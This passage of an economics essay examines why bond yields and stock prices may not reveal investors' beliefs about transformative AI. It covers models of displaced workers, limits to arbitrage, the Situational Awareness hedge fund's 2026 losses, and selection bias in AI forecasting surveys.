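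If a boom and stagnation are separate possible futures, fear of stagnation cannot keep interest rates low when investors think a boom is very likely. But rates could stay low despite a very likely boom if bondholders would not share in its gains.

### Workers who can buy only bonds

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution posted his paper's abstract in May 2026. In the model, AI automates most human labour, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero, while the equity premium grows from 6% to over 20%.

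The workers in the model live on their wages and cannot buy risky capital, such as shares in AI companies. When they expect machines to replace them, they put as much as they can into safe assets. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, calls this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The high demand for safe assets lets borrowers pay almost no interest.

Under the benchmark formula, an interest rate of zero requires workers who hold bonds to expect their spending to shrink by roughly 1% a year. After twenty years they would consume 18% less, while an economy growing 11% a year would be eight times its original size. If they began with half of all consumption, their share would fall to about 5%.

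The model predicts slightly lower yields at every maturity before AI has had its full effect, even if adoption is fast. Bond buyers who were nearly sure of AGI might then accept almost the same yield as buyers who dismissed it. If the model is right, bond yields are nearly useless as a guide to timelines.

Its weak point is the assumption that the people who set bond prices cannot buy shares. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy an index fund, and now even shares in Anthropic. Pension funds, banks and foreign governments own many Treasury bonds, and most of these investors can buy shares too. But many workers have too little money to replace their wages with dividends, so they could fear AI even with full access to the stock market. PIMCO argues that this makes AI different from the technology boom of the late 1990s, when income gains were widespread. Share prices now suggest that a small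 group of owners will collect most of the gains, which could make everyone else more cautious.

If the model is right, workers in jobs exposed to AI should save more as AI improves. They should put the extra savings mainly into deposits and bonds, and those who own no shares should increase their saving the most. If workers in exposed jobs did not save more, that would cast serious doubt on the model.

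### A race to own AI

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finding that one-year interest rates would rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without a race for wealth.

AI replaces human labour in this model too, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. But every household can buy capital, and the amount it owns when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital receives 10% more AI labour. Bonds do not count towards this allocation, so people will hold them only if the interest makes up for the AI labour they would have received by owning capital instead.

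Suppose capital earns 3% a year, and there is a 3% chance that transformative AI arrives within the year. If each dollar of capital would then bring AI labour worth $3 in today's terms, that chance adds 9 cents to the dollar's expected return, so a bond has to pay about 12% to compete. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds because they are all identical.

The predicted direction of bond yields depends on whether workers can buy the capital that replaces them. If they can, they avoid bonds and yields rise sharply, but if they can't, they buy many more bonds and yields fall. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

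The ordinary ten-year Treasury yield is near 5%, which shows no sign of the race for AI labour. Few households may expect transformative AI. The model assumes they all share the timelines of Metaculus or Ajeya Cotra, and Maresca accepts that the average household probably doesn't. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household can get more only if others get less. In reality, companies are adding computing capacity every month, and people who could buy AI labour later would have less reason to rush.

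Both motives could operate at once and leave yields near 3%, but only if their large effects almost cancelled out and kept doing so as beliefs about AI changed.

### Owners who keep saving

Low rates could also come from the winners. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that workers spend all their wages, while the owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save a growing share of their income as they get richer. AI shifts income towards these owners, and their extra saving pushes the interest rate down. Once the economy has settled, the rate is:

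r = ρ / (1 + ωW)

W is the owners' wealth, and ω (omega, which Caballero writes as θ) is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and ωW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. It falls to 1% if AI triples the owners' wealth.

The boom itself raises rates. Companies compete for money to build data centers, and owners cut their own spending to supply it. While the economy is changing, the rate is ρ minus ω times the owners' consumption, plus the growth rate of that consumption. In the example, ω times the owners' consumption starts at 2%. If their consumption then grows 3% a year, the rate is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5%. Rates would rise from 2% to 5% during the boom, then fall to 1%.

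In Caballero's model, the economy reaches the last stage only if investors overvalue AI for long enough to build a large stock of capital. If they lose confidence too soon, investment collapses and the economy gradually returns to where it started. If the correction comes later, share prices fall but the data centers remain, and the economy ends up with higher wages and a lower interest rate. A deeper sell-off than the one in autumn 2026 could therefore prevent the low rates that the model otherwise predicts.

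Investors who expected this path should accept lower yields for the 2040s than for the early 2030s. The latest ten-year and thirty-year real yields are almost equal, which implies a rate of about 3% for both the first ten years and the following twenty. Investors usually want extra compensation for holding longer bonds, which could hide a modest expected fall in rates, but there is no sign of a large one.

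### Faster growth and safer government debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron start from the government's budget. A Treasury bond is ultimately a claim on future taxes, so faster growth can make it more valuable.

Their estimates use figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect. Rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while the cost of Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Social Security benefits follow wages only after a long delay.

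By this calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth a year raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 70 basis points, although the same article elsewhere gives 101. With half a point of extra growth, government debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

These figures make the fall in yields around AI releases more plausible. If yields fall by 70 basis points for each 0.1-point rise in expected growth, the falls that Kung and colleagues measured imply that investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.01 points per release, or roughly 0.2 points over all 17. That total is close to the 0.3 points that Goldman Sachs and the Dallas Federal Reserve expect from AI. Under the simple theory, expected growth would have had to fall by nearly 1.5 points to explain the moves that Andrews and Farboodi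 found.

If the explanation is fiscal, Treasuries should gain more than corporate bonds. Kung and colleagues found that they did, but only by a tiny amount, and Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on both fell by similar amounts. Lower expected inflation would lower yields on both kinds of bond, but it cannot explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

The government might also fail to keep the money. Congress used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years, partly through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists other possible costs, including support for displaced workers, pensions for people who live longer and an AI arms race. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, warned that AI could reduce federal revenue by shifting income from labour to capital, which the government generally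 taxes more lightly (Fortune, 2026).

That last point means the explanations are in tension. In Maresca's and Caballero's models, interest rates fall because income moves from workers to owners. The more income moves, the less public finances are likely to improve, so adding the full effects together would exaggerate the fall in yields.

### AI shares as insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) uses the fear of displacement to explain share prices. Shares in AI companies will probably do well if AI takes people's jobs, so people may buy them as insurance, even at prices that look too high for the profits they expect.

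AI wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, and agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced the model, proofs, calculations and text. Chen picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. He warns in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The pricing results do not depend on that proposition.

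In the main example, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen's model assumes strong risk aversion (a coefficient of 4), so an extra dollar becomes worth (1/0.75)⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to that household. Dividends from AI companies also rise 3.2-fold, because those companies take a larger share of a larger economy. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

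The table applies these numbers to a claim on next year's dividend, with a 1% chance of a singularity. It leaves out ordinary growth and the discount for waiting. The last row shows what the same claims would be worth to an investor who shared fully in the 50% gain.

| | AI company | Other company |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend without a singularity | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Dividend after a singularity | $3.20 | $1.20 |
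| Value to a displaced investor | $1.09 | $1.03 |
| Value to an investor who shares in the gain | $1.00 | $0.99 |

The AI company pays the same dividends in both cases, but the investor who fears displacement will pay about 10% more for them. That premium is for a single year's dividend, and it builds up over all the later ones. In the full model with a 1% yearly risk, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. With a 0.1% risk, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

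These price levels are far from actual market prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its dividends. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, but it is still another reason not to treat high AI share prices as a forecast of AI profits.

The same assumptions imply that a 1% yearly risk of displacement lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points, because displaced households also value a safe dollar more. Fear of AI could therefore raise AI share prices and hold down bond yields at the same time.

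In Chen's model the premium exists because founders and early investors hold AI capital that the public cannot buy. If households could buy all of it, most of the premium would disappear. Large stock market listings such as Anthropic's should therefore reduce what investors pay for older AI shares as insurance. Those shares fell in November 2026, but doubts about financing and data centers are a simpler explanation.

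### What AI releases can test

Andrews and Farboodi considered three explanations, one from Maresca, one from Caballero, and one from Kung and colleagues, and concluded that they could not distinguish between them with their data. None of the three directly explains why yields fell when forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier but did not rise when forecasters moved them later.

The size of the falls is also hard to reconcile with Maresca's model, which predicts only a slight effect. Thirty falls of about ten basis points, if they all lasted, would total about three percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimate, a total fall of 23–35 basis points in the natural rate across their three-day windows, fits the model much better.

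Björkegren's comparison of open and closed models is a better test of these explanations. Yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones. If closed models concentrate income in a few companies and open ones spread it more widely, Maresca and Caballero can explain at least the direction of the difference. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because a free model that makes workers more productive should also increase tax revenue. The result supports the inequality explanations only modestly, because the rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones.

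### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Barr and Warsh of the Federal Reserve disagree even about an ordinary productivity boom. Barr thinks it would raise the natural rate slightly, while Warsh expects rapid growth without inflation. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explained that growth without inflation would tend to justify lower rates than such rapid growth normally would. The economist Paul Krugman disputes this in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, where he counts Stephen Miran, the former Federal Reserve governor, among those who share Warsh's view. Krugman argues that a major acceleration in productivity would probably require higher rates.

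The two sides are partly discussing different things. Warsh's case is mainly about inflation. If AI makes goods cheaper, the Fed can hold its policy rate lower while inflation falls. Barr's estimate concerns the natural rate, which is adjusted for inflation. The Fed aims for 2% inflation in the long run whatever AI does to costs, so a burst of falling prices would justify lower rates only for a time, after which the natural rate matters more.

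Timing also complicates the dispute. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, worries that people will smooth their consumption by spending their expected gains before AI has produced them. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), he calls this "counting-the-chickens" behaviour and warns that it could revive inflation unless the Fed keeps rates higher. Warsh also expects spending on data centers to raise prices over the next year, before AI lowers them.

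Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, explains that a one-time improvement in productivity raises the natural rate temporarily, while a lasting acceleration in growth raises it permanently.

So far there is little evidence of Warsh's disinflation. Writing for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) found in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data center investment was pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment was offsetting this for now. He found that lower prices from AI were possible but not yet evident. The dispute is also about modest changes in the natural rate, so it offers little help to someone who expects growth of 30%.

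### When growth reaches 30%

Most of these models are less able to explain low rates when growth is faster. In Kung and colleagues' model, real interest rates rise about one-for-one with growth in the long run. This cancels about half of the fiscal gain in their main example, where the value of the debt rises by $1.3 trillion but would rise by $2.5 trillion if rates didn't change. At 30% growth, the same rule would add 28 percentage points to real rates. Better public finances could offset only a little of that, because they work mainly by reducing expected inflation and the extra return investors want for risk. The model can explain why a hint of faster growth lowers ordinary bond yields, but not why real yields would stay near 3% during explosive growth.

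In Caballero's model, the interest rate is low once the boom has ended. In the numerical example, if the owners' spending grew 30% a year, the rate would start at 32%. Their desire for wealth would bring it back to 2% only after their spending had risen sixteenfold, which would take about a decade. Wachter and Wachter also find that AI raises the safe rate very little, but only because booms are rare in their model.

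Models of displaced workers can still produce low interest rates when the economy grows 30% a year, but they imply that bondholders' share of consumption shrinks to almost nothing. Twenty years of such growth would make the economy 190 times as large. Bondholders whose spending grew 2% a year would consume about 1.5 times as much as before, so if they began with half of all consumption, they would end with 0.4%.

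The owners would also have to pass up an enormous profit. If they can borrow at a safe rate of 3% and AI capital earns far more, they should borrow from frightened workers to build more of it, which would push rates up. Maresca's equity premium of over 20% can persist only if something stops owners from borrowing this way, such as limits on borrowing or a serious risk of ruin. AI companies already borrow heavily, and the more easily they can borrow, the harder it is for the safe rate to stay low. Chen's model breaks down in its more extreme example, in which the economy grows tenfold and the typical household's consumption halves. AI shares become so valuable as insurance that the model gives them no finite price.

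Yields are therefore weaker evidence of investors' beliefs than Chow and colleagues' simple formula implies. A real yield of 3% is still strong evidence that investors are not confident of sharing in explosive growth soon, but it is much weaker evidence that they don't expect growth of perhaps 10% a year with the gains going to other people.

### When the fear is extinction

None of these explanations applies if AI causes extinction, because nobody would be left to need replacement wages, enjoy wealth or collect on a government bond. A greater risk of extinction should therefore still raise yields. It also makes AI shares less useful as insurance. In Chen's example, where a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is twice that of other shares if every singularity leaves survivors, but only 1.7 times if one in five ends in extinction.

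Fear of displacement could still hide the effect of fear of extinction on bond yields. The table shows how likely displacement must be, over the life of a bond, to leave its yield unchanged. It assumes that displaced bondholders consume 25% less than they otherwise would.

| Chance of extinction | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
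| 20% | 60% | 26% | 9% |
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | 23% |

The "impossible" entries are cases in which the chances of extinction and displacement would add up to more than 100%. Fear of displacement can easily offset the effect of a small extinction risk on yields, so today's yields do not rule out a 5% risk. An investor who saw a 50% chance of extinction within thirty years would accept a normal yield only if they also feared displacement and were very risk-averse. With risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, even a 50% chance of displacement would leave the thirty-year yield about 0.4 percentage points higher than without AI.

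## If the prices are wrong, why does no one correct them?

Long-term interest rates could also be low because bond investors have misjudged AI. In 2023 Chow and colleagues estimated that investors who spotted such an error could gain about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market. Trading to profit from such errors, which economists call arbitrage, normally corrects them.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how arbitrage can fail even when traders know the right price. In its simplest example, two almost identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader puts down deposits totalling 6,500 marks, buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. If the two prices meet, the trader earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay the exchange another 5,000. A trader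 who can't pay has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices are certain to meet eventually.

Most professional traders manage other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients can't easily judge a strategy, so they judge it by its results. When a wrong price becomes more wrong, a trader betting against it loses money and clients withdraw, just when the expected profit from the bet is greatest.

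Shleifer and Vishny illustrate this with a model, rescaled here to an asset worth $100. Pessimistic investors would push its price down to $70, but informed traders spend $20 on it and hold the price at $90. The pessimists then become more pessimistic and would push the price to $60. If the informed traders still had $20, the price would be $80. But they have lost about $3 and their clients withdraw another 60 cents, so the price falls to about $76 and the traders sell part of their holding when it is cheapest.

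Lenders can force sales even faster than clients can, because they usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral is worth little more than the loan. New funds are especially vulnerable because they have no long record to reassure clients or lenders.

A bet on AI is riskier than the German trade because nothing forces bond yields to reflect AI by a known date, and investors can't hedge by buying a correctly priced equivalent of the thirty-year bond.

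### Selling a thirty-year bond short

To sell a bond short, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Suppose a fund does this with a thirty-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond that yields 2.75% and pays $100 at maturity. With continuous compounding, the bond sells for $43.82. The table shows what happens a year later, adjusted for inflation and before any interest on the cash from the sale.

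| Yield a year later | Price of the bond | Result on $100 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | $21.82 | Gain of $50 million |
| 2.75% | $45.05 | Loss of $3 million |
| 1.75% | $60.20 | Loss of $37 million |

The gain requires investors to change their minds a great deal. By the approximation used earlier for thirty-year bonds, a rise of 2.5 percentage points means that investors have gone from seeing no chance of a boom or extinction to seeing a chance of just over 50%.

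The fund also needs margin, which is money it sets aside to cover losses. Suppose its lenders require 20% of the position, and the fund has $20 million. If yields immediately fall by 0.3 points, the bond's price rises 9% and the fund loses $9.4 million. To meet the 20% requirement with the money it has left, it must buy back about half the position. If yields then rise to 5.25% within the year, the fund makes $19 million instead of $50 million. An immediate fall of 0.6 points would have wiped out the fund's $20 million.

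Waiting is expensive too. The fund owes the bond's 2.75% yield, while its cash might earn 1.5% above inflation. If yields never moved, the difference would cost the fund about $15 million over ten years, three quarters of its starting capital.

Past yields show how long a trader might have to wait for a profit. Someone who shorted a thirty-year bond at the average real yield of 2017, and held cash that kept pace with inflation, would have been down 38% by 2021 and up 26% by May 2026. A trader with 20% margin would have been forced out long before the trade became profitable.

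Long-term investors don't face this problem if they already own the bonds. A pension fund that expected yields to reach 5.25% could sell its thirty-year bonds and hold short-term ones without borrowing or facing margin calls. Limits to arbitrage can explain why a few well-informed traders fail to correct the price, but not why most owners keep their bonds. Those owners must either not expect yields to rise or have other reasons to hold the bonds.

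### Winning before money loses its value

Even a trader with unlimited patience may have no reason to make the bet. Suppose an asset pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If money is useless by then, because everyone is either dead or has all they want, the payment is worth nothing to the asset's owner. Nobody would buy the asset the day before, so nobody would buy it the day before that either. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies a price of zero today.

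Critics of Chow and colleagues apply the same logic to interest rates. They argue that an investor who shorts bonds profits only if yields rise while money is still useful, which requires many other people to recognise early enough what is coming and to save less in response. On this view, an investor who is sure about AI but doubts that others will notice should not make the trade.

The objection is strong for sudden extinction but much weaker for a boom. Yields would jump once investors saw that growth had reached 30%, before people became unimaginably rich. After a year of such growth, people would consume 30% more, and under the benchmark preferences used earlier, an extra dollar would still be worth 77% as much to them as before. The short seller would have years to enjoy the profit.

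### Borrowing to spend

A believer can also gain by borrowing now and spending the money, even if other traders notice AI too late or never agree. Suppose a thirty-year loan would be barely worth taking if the future were ordinary, and the borrower thinks there is a 50% chance that a boom or extinction will make the repayment irrelevant. Every $100 of spending today then costs the borrower the equivalent of $50.

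This refutes the claim that nobody can profit from knowing that transformative AI is near. In practice, though, few people can borrow much on these terms. Lenders want collateral or a reliable income, and they charge households more than they charge the US government. Most household loans also require repayments from the start. On a thirty-year mortgage with a real interest rate of 4%, someone who expected AI to make debt irrelevant in ten years would still have to make payments worth 47% of the loan's value before then.

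The effect on interest rates would also be small. If 100,000 believers each borrowed an extra $500,000 and spent it within a year, the total would be $50 billion. That is about 0.16% of annual US output, and less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together expected to invest in 2026.

Professional advisers have little reason to encourage such borrowing. A commenter on an appendix to the essay by Chow and colleagues argued that stock analysts earn money by finding mispriced stocks, but no one will pay an analyst to work out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend. If so, investors could price companies carefully relative to each other and still give little thought to the level of interest rates. But many bond traders forecast that level for a living, and AI-driven growth would matter to them whatever they thought about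 doom.

### How much money moves a price

Chow and colleagues reply that markets can be efficient without a consensus. The best-informed people have the most to gain from trading, and a price can move with little trading if everyone draws the same conclusion from the news.

Trading corrects prices less well when investors see the same news and disagree. If believers bid up a price, sceptics see an overpriced asset and sell it to them, so believers can correct the price only if they have enough money to outweigh the sceptics. If prices reflect an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and believers see a 90% chance of a boom or extinction within thirty years while everyone else sees none, then the chance implied by prices is 90% multiplied by the believers' share of wealth.

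| Believers' share of wealth | Average probability | Increase in the thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 9% | 0.31 points |
| 30% | 27% | 1.05 points |
| 50% | 45% | 2.0 points |

Kung and colleagues' figures imply that US government debt is worth roughly $32 trillion. If investors with $1 trillion came to believe in short AI timelines, their capital would equal about 3% of that debt, enough to raise its yield by about a tenth of a percentage point. They could borrow to take larger positions, but they would then risk margin calls.

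The best-informed investors can gain more influence on prices over time, because correct bets make them richer and attract new clients. This can make prices more accurate only if those investors survive their losses along the way. The largest known bet on short timelines barely survived its losses in July 2026.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, in which he predicted AGI within a few years and a race to build it. He then started a hedge fund with the same name, though he had never managed money professionally. By October 2025, the fund had more than $1.5 billion (Goldman 2025, *As AI bubble warnings mount*).

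US regulators require large funds to list their American shares and options every quarter. HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP* shows that the fund's reported total rose from $1.0 billion in March 2025 to $5.5 billion in December, $13.7 billion in March 2026 and $20.2 billion in June. These totals can mislead because the filings count each option at the value of the shares it covers, rather than the option's own value. The filings also leave out short positions, private companies and most foreign shares.

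The March 2026 total was mostly a bet on falling prices. Arkolith, a site that analyses such filings, found $8.5 billion in put options, which gain value when a share falls, compared with $3.9 billion in shares and $1.4 billion in call options, which gain value when a share rises. According to Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker's *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), the shares were mainly in companies that supply AI with power and data centers, and the fund had large options positions against chipmakers. Someone can expect AGI soon and still think particular AI shares are overpriced.

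HoldingsIntel classifies the entire June portfolio as shares, with more than half in the memory-chip makers Sandisk and Micron. If that is right, the fund had dropped much of its protection just before AI shares fell.

The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. Then Sandisk, Micron and two other large holdings from the March filing each fell more than 35% in July. Short positions in software companies such as Adobe also lost money, Faber reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (2026). Banks that had lent to the fund demanded more margin. Within 24 hours the fund sold about $16 billion of shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. The shares sold at a discount of more than 10%, according to 证券时报's *大跌67%！“AI股神”道歉，基金资产急剧缩水* (2026).

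Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, put the fund's assets at $45 billion in early July and about $10 billion after the sale, with reported leverage of up to 400%. Faber put them at $24 billion shortly before the sale. Assets bought with borrowed money may account for much of the difference.

Even so, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund gained 88.5% after fees from January to September. On these figures, $100 invested at the start of 2026 grew to about $539 by the end of June, then shrank to about $189 by the end of September. Clients who joined at the end of June had lost almost two thirds of their money by then.

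Much of this fits Shleifer and Vishny's account. The fund was young, it held a few volatile shares, and its lenders forced it to sell after prices fell. Aschenbrenner told clients that it had suffered something like a bank run, and he partly blamed short sellers who targeted its holdings.

Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, also became more cautious after it lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that stake. It cut its risk-taking, including in some unrelated strategies, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. The firm was not short of money, since it had still earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue that year.

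Shleifer and Vishny doubted that outsiders would step in quickly when specialists had to sell, but Citadel did so within a day. Its flagship fund rose 5.9% that month, one of its best in years, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. Investors with spare cash can therefore limit a forced sale and earn the profit the seller had hoped for.

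The July losses are weak evidence of whether Aschenbrenner's timeline was wrong. They do show that an investor who bets on a timeline can lose control of the position years before anyone knows whether the timeline was right. The fund survived partly because of its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

After the crisis, Aschenbrenner promised clients he would stop using borrowed money. By November he was talking to banks about borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund had also gone back to buying AI shares. At the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, though the fund may have sold its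 stake before then.

### Why believers prefer AI shares

One of the fund's investors told Goldman that Aschenbrenner wanted to bet on AGI in "the most liquid markets in the world". Treasury bonds are among the easiest assets to trade in large amounts, but the filings and news reports describe only positions in shares and options.

Shares have earned far more than bets against bonds. A short position in a thirty-year inflation-linked bond from January 2023 to May 2026 would have gained about 26%, if the cash from the sale had kept pace with inflation. A short seller who doesn't borrow can never gain more than 100% of the amount sold, since a bond's price cannot fall below zero. Situational Awareness gained more than 1,000% between its launch in 2024 and July 2026, helped by borrowing. Even after the July loss, an investor who joined at the launch would have had more than three times their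 money.

Buying shares can also pay off much sooner than shorting bonds, because it depends on a smaller change. A memory chip maker earns more as soon as companies build data centers, but bond yields rise a lot only if investors expect a boom or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi's study found that yields even fell around new AI releases, so anyone shorting bonds would have lost money.

People who believe AGI is near may also expect ownership to matter after it arrives. Governments that want more computing power have a reason to let investors keep their profits, and a philanthropist who invests could use the profits to make AI safer. A bet on shares pays most in futures where AI companies prosper and property rights survive.

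These preferences help explain how AI shares could rise sharply while long-term bonds barely reflected short timelines. Traders who believe in AGI have better uses for limited capital than correcting the bond market. Low bond yields are therefore weaker evidence of what the most convinced investors think. Those investors could still be wrong about AGI, since they might have earned the same returns if AI were merely a very profitable technology.

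### Should people who fear catastrophe short the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who worry about existential risk from AI should bet against the stock market. He sees this as insurance rather than gambling. He rejects several common excuses for not doing so, including that money is useless if the world ends and that nobody knows when it will.

Part of his challenge is fair. A catastrophe need not be sudden or complete, and share prices might fall at the first serious signs of trouble. Anyone who had shorted those shares would have money when it was most useful, perhaps to help prevent something worse. But a short position pays only if the danger lowers share prices while the trader can still collect.

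| How the danger develops | Likely effect on shares beforehand | Result for a short seller |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone without warning | Little change, or a rise | No time to collect |
| Companies profit from a reckless race | A rise | Losses, and perhaps a forced exit |
| Accidents or conflict alarm investors | A fall | A profit while money is still useful |

Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of sudden catastrophe, a 10% chance of visible trouble in which shares halve, and an 80% chance that shares rise 40%. Shorting $100 of shares has an expected gain of $5 from the visible trouble and an expected loss of $32 from the rising market. The short is worthwhile only if a dollar during the trouble is worth more than six times as much to them as a dollar in the rising market. That might be true for someone who would lose their job and savings in a crash, but it is less likely for someone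 with a secure income and few shares.

Not knowing the date also matters more than Cowen allows. A short seller who is ten years early may have to cover losses from a decade of rising prices. Put options limit the loss to what the buyer paid, but they expire, so someone who wants protection for 15 or 20 years has to keep buying new ones. A short position can also profit for unrelated reasons, as it would have in autumn 2026, when shares fell because of data centers and borrowing costs.

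People who fear a slow and visible crisis therefore have a reason to consider some protection or to own fewer shares. A short position offers almost nothing to people who mainly fear sudden extinction. They would do better to spend somewhat more now or give the money to safety work.

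## Who holds each belief, and who has been more accurate?

People who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to work on AI, answer forecasting questions about it and buy AI shares. Many owners of Treasury bonds hold them for reasons unrelated to AI. So neither the forecasts nor the bond market reflects the average view of well-informed people. Either side could still be right, but past forecasts can show which has made larger errors.

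### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and 15% of those it contacted responded. That is a good rate for such a large survey, but the result could have been different if the other 85% had responded too. For example, if half of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2047 but only 40% of the non-respondents did, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 41.5%.

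Researchers who think the subject is silly may be the least likely to answer surveys about it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes an expert survey from the early 2010s, quotes a conference speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The organisers then pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email, and three replied. Two expected human-level AI earlier than was typical of their group, and the third gave a date later than the median but earlier than the mean. Since the other 25 still did not answer, these replies provide almost no evidence about whether the survey underrepresented sceptics.

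AI Impacts tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left in protest at the later questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

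Those checks mainly concern risk. The evidence on timelines suggests a small bias towards later dates, if any. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machines sooner, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

Respondents also tend to be more junior than non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents to the 2016 survey averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) found that respondents to a 2019 survey had lower citation impact than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than university researchers do, as the views of Anthropic's staff suggest, such surveys would give dates that are too late.

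### Volunteers, employees and shared circles

Selection effects are much stronger when forecasters volunteer. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people to predict what would happen in 2025, mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for a nearly identical milestone. The volunteers answered more than a year later, when AI was better, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 17-year difference.

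Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to keep updating a forecast about it.

AI company leaders have a financial interest in short timelines because investors who believe AGI is near may pay more for their companies' shares. Anthropic's share sale raised over $93 billion, and its seven founders together cashed out nearly $2 billion, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But many employees probably joined AI companies because they already expected AI to be important. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that views varied much more within each group than between groups, so a person's employer explains little of what they believe.

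Many of the best-known forecasters work together. The AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI analyzed the 2025 survey together. Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, and Lifland gave feedback on the analysis. Todd, who scored other people's forecasts, is a member of the LEAP panel. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for the survey of economists and commissioned AI questions from Metaculus in 2019.

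These people often disagree in public, and a shared funder doesn't make their results wrong. But people who read the same arguments and study the same charts are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is c. Their average is then only as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

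If the errors of the 1,900 people behind the Metaculus AGI estimate have an average pairwise correlation of 0.1, the group is equivalent to about ten independent forecasters. If the correlation is 0.3, it is equivalent to about three, and adding another thousand people would make almost no difference. Bond prices have the same problem, since traders also read one another's research.

### Who owns Treasury bonds

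In 2025 central banks and foreign governments owned more than a quarter of the nearly $30 trillion of Treasury debt held outside the US government's own accounts. The Federal Reserve held a little over $4 trillion, and foreign governments and central banks held somewhat less than half of the roughly $9 trillion owned by foreign investors. The Fed bought bonds mainly to support the economy and keep markets working, while foreign central banks hold dollars to protect their currencies. Neither is likely to sell just because a new AI model makes an economic boom seem more probable.

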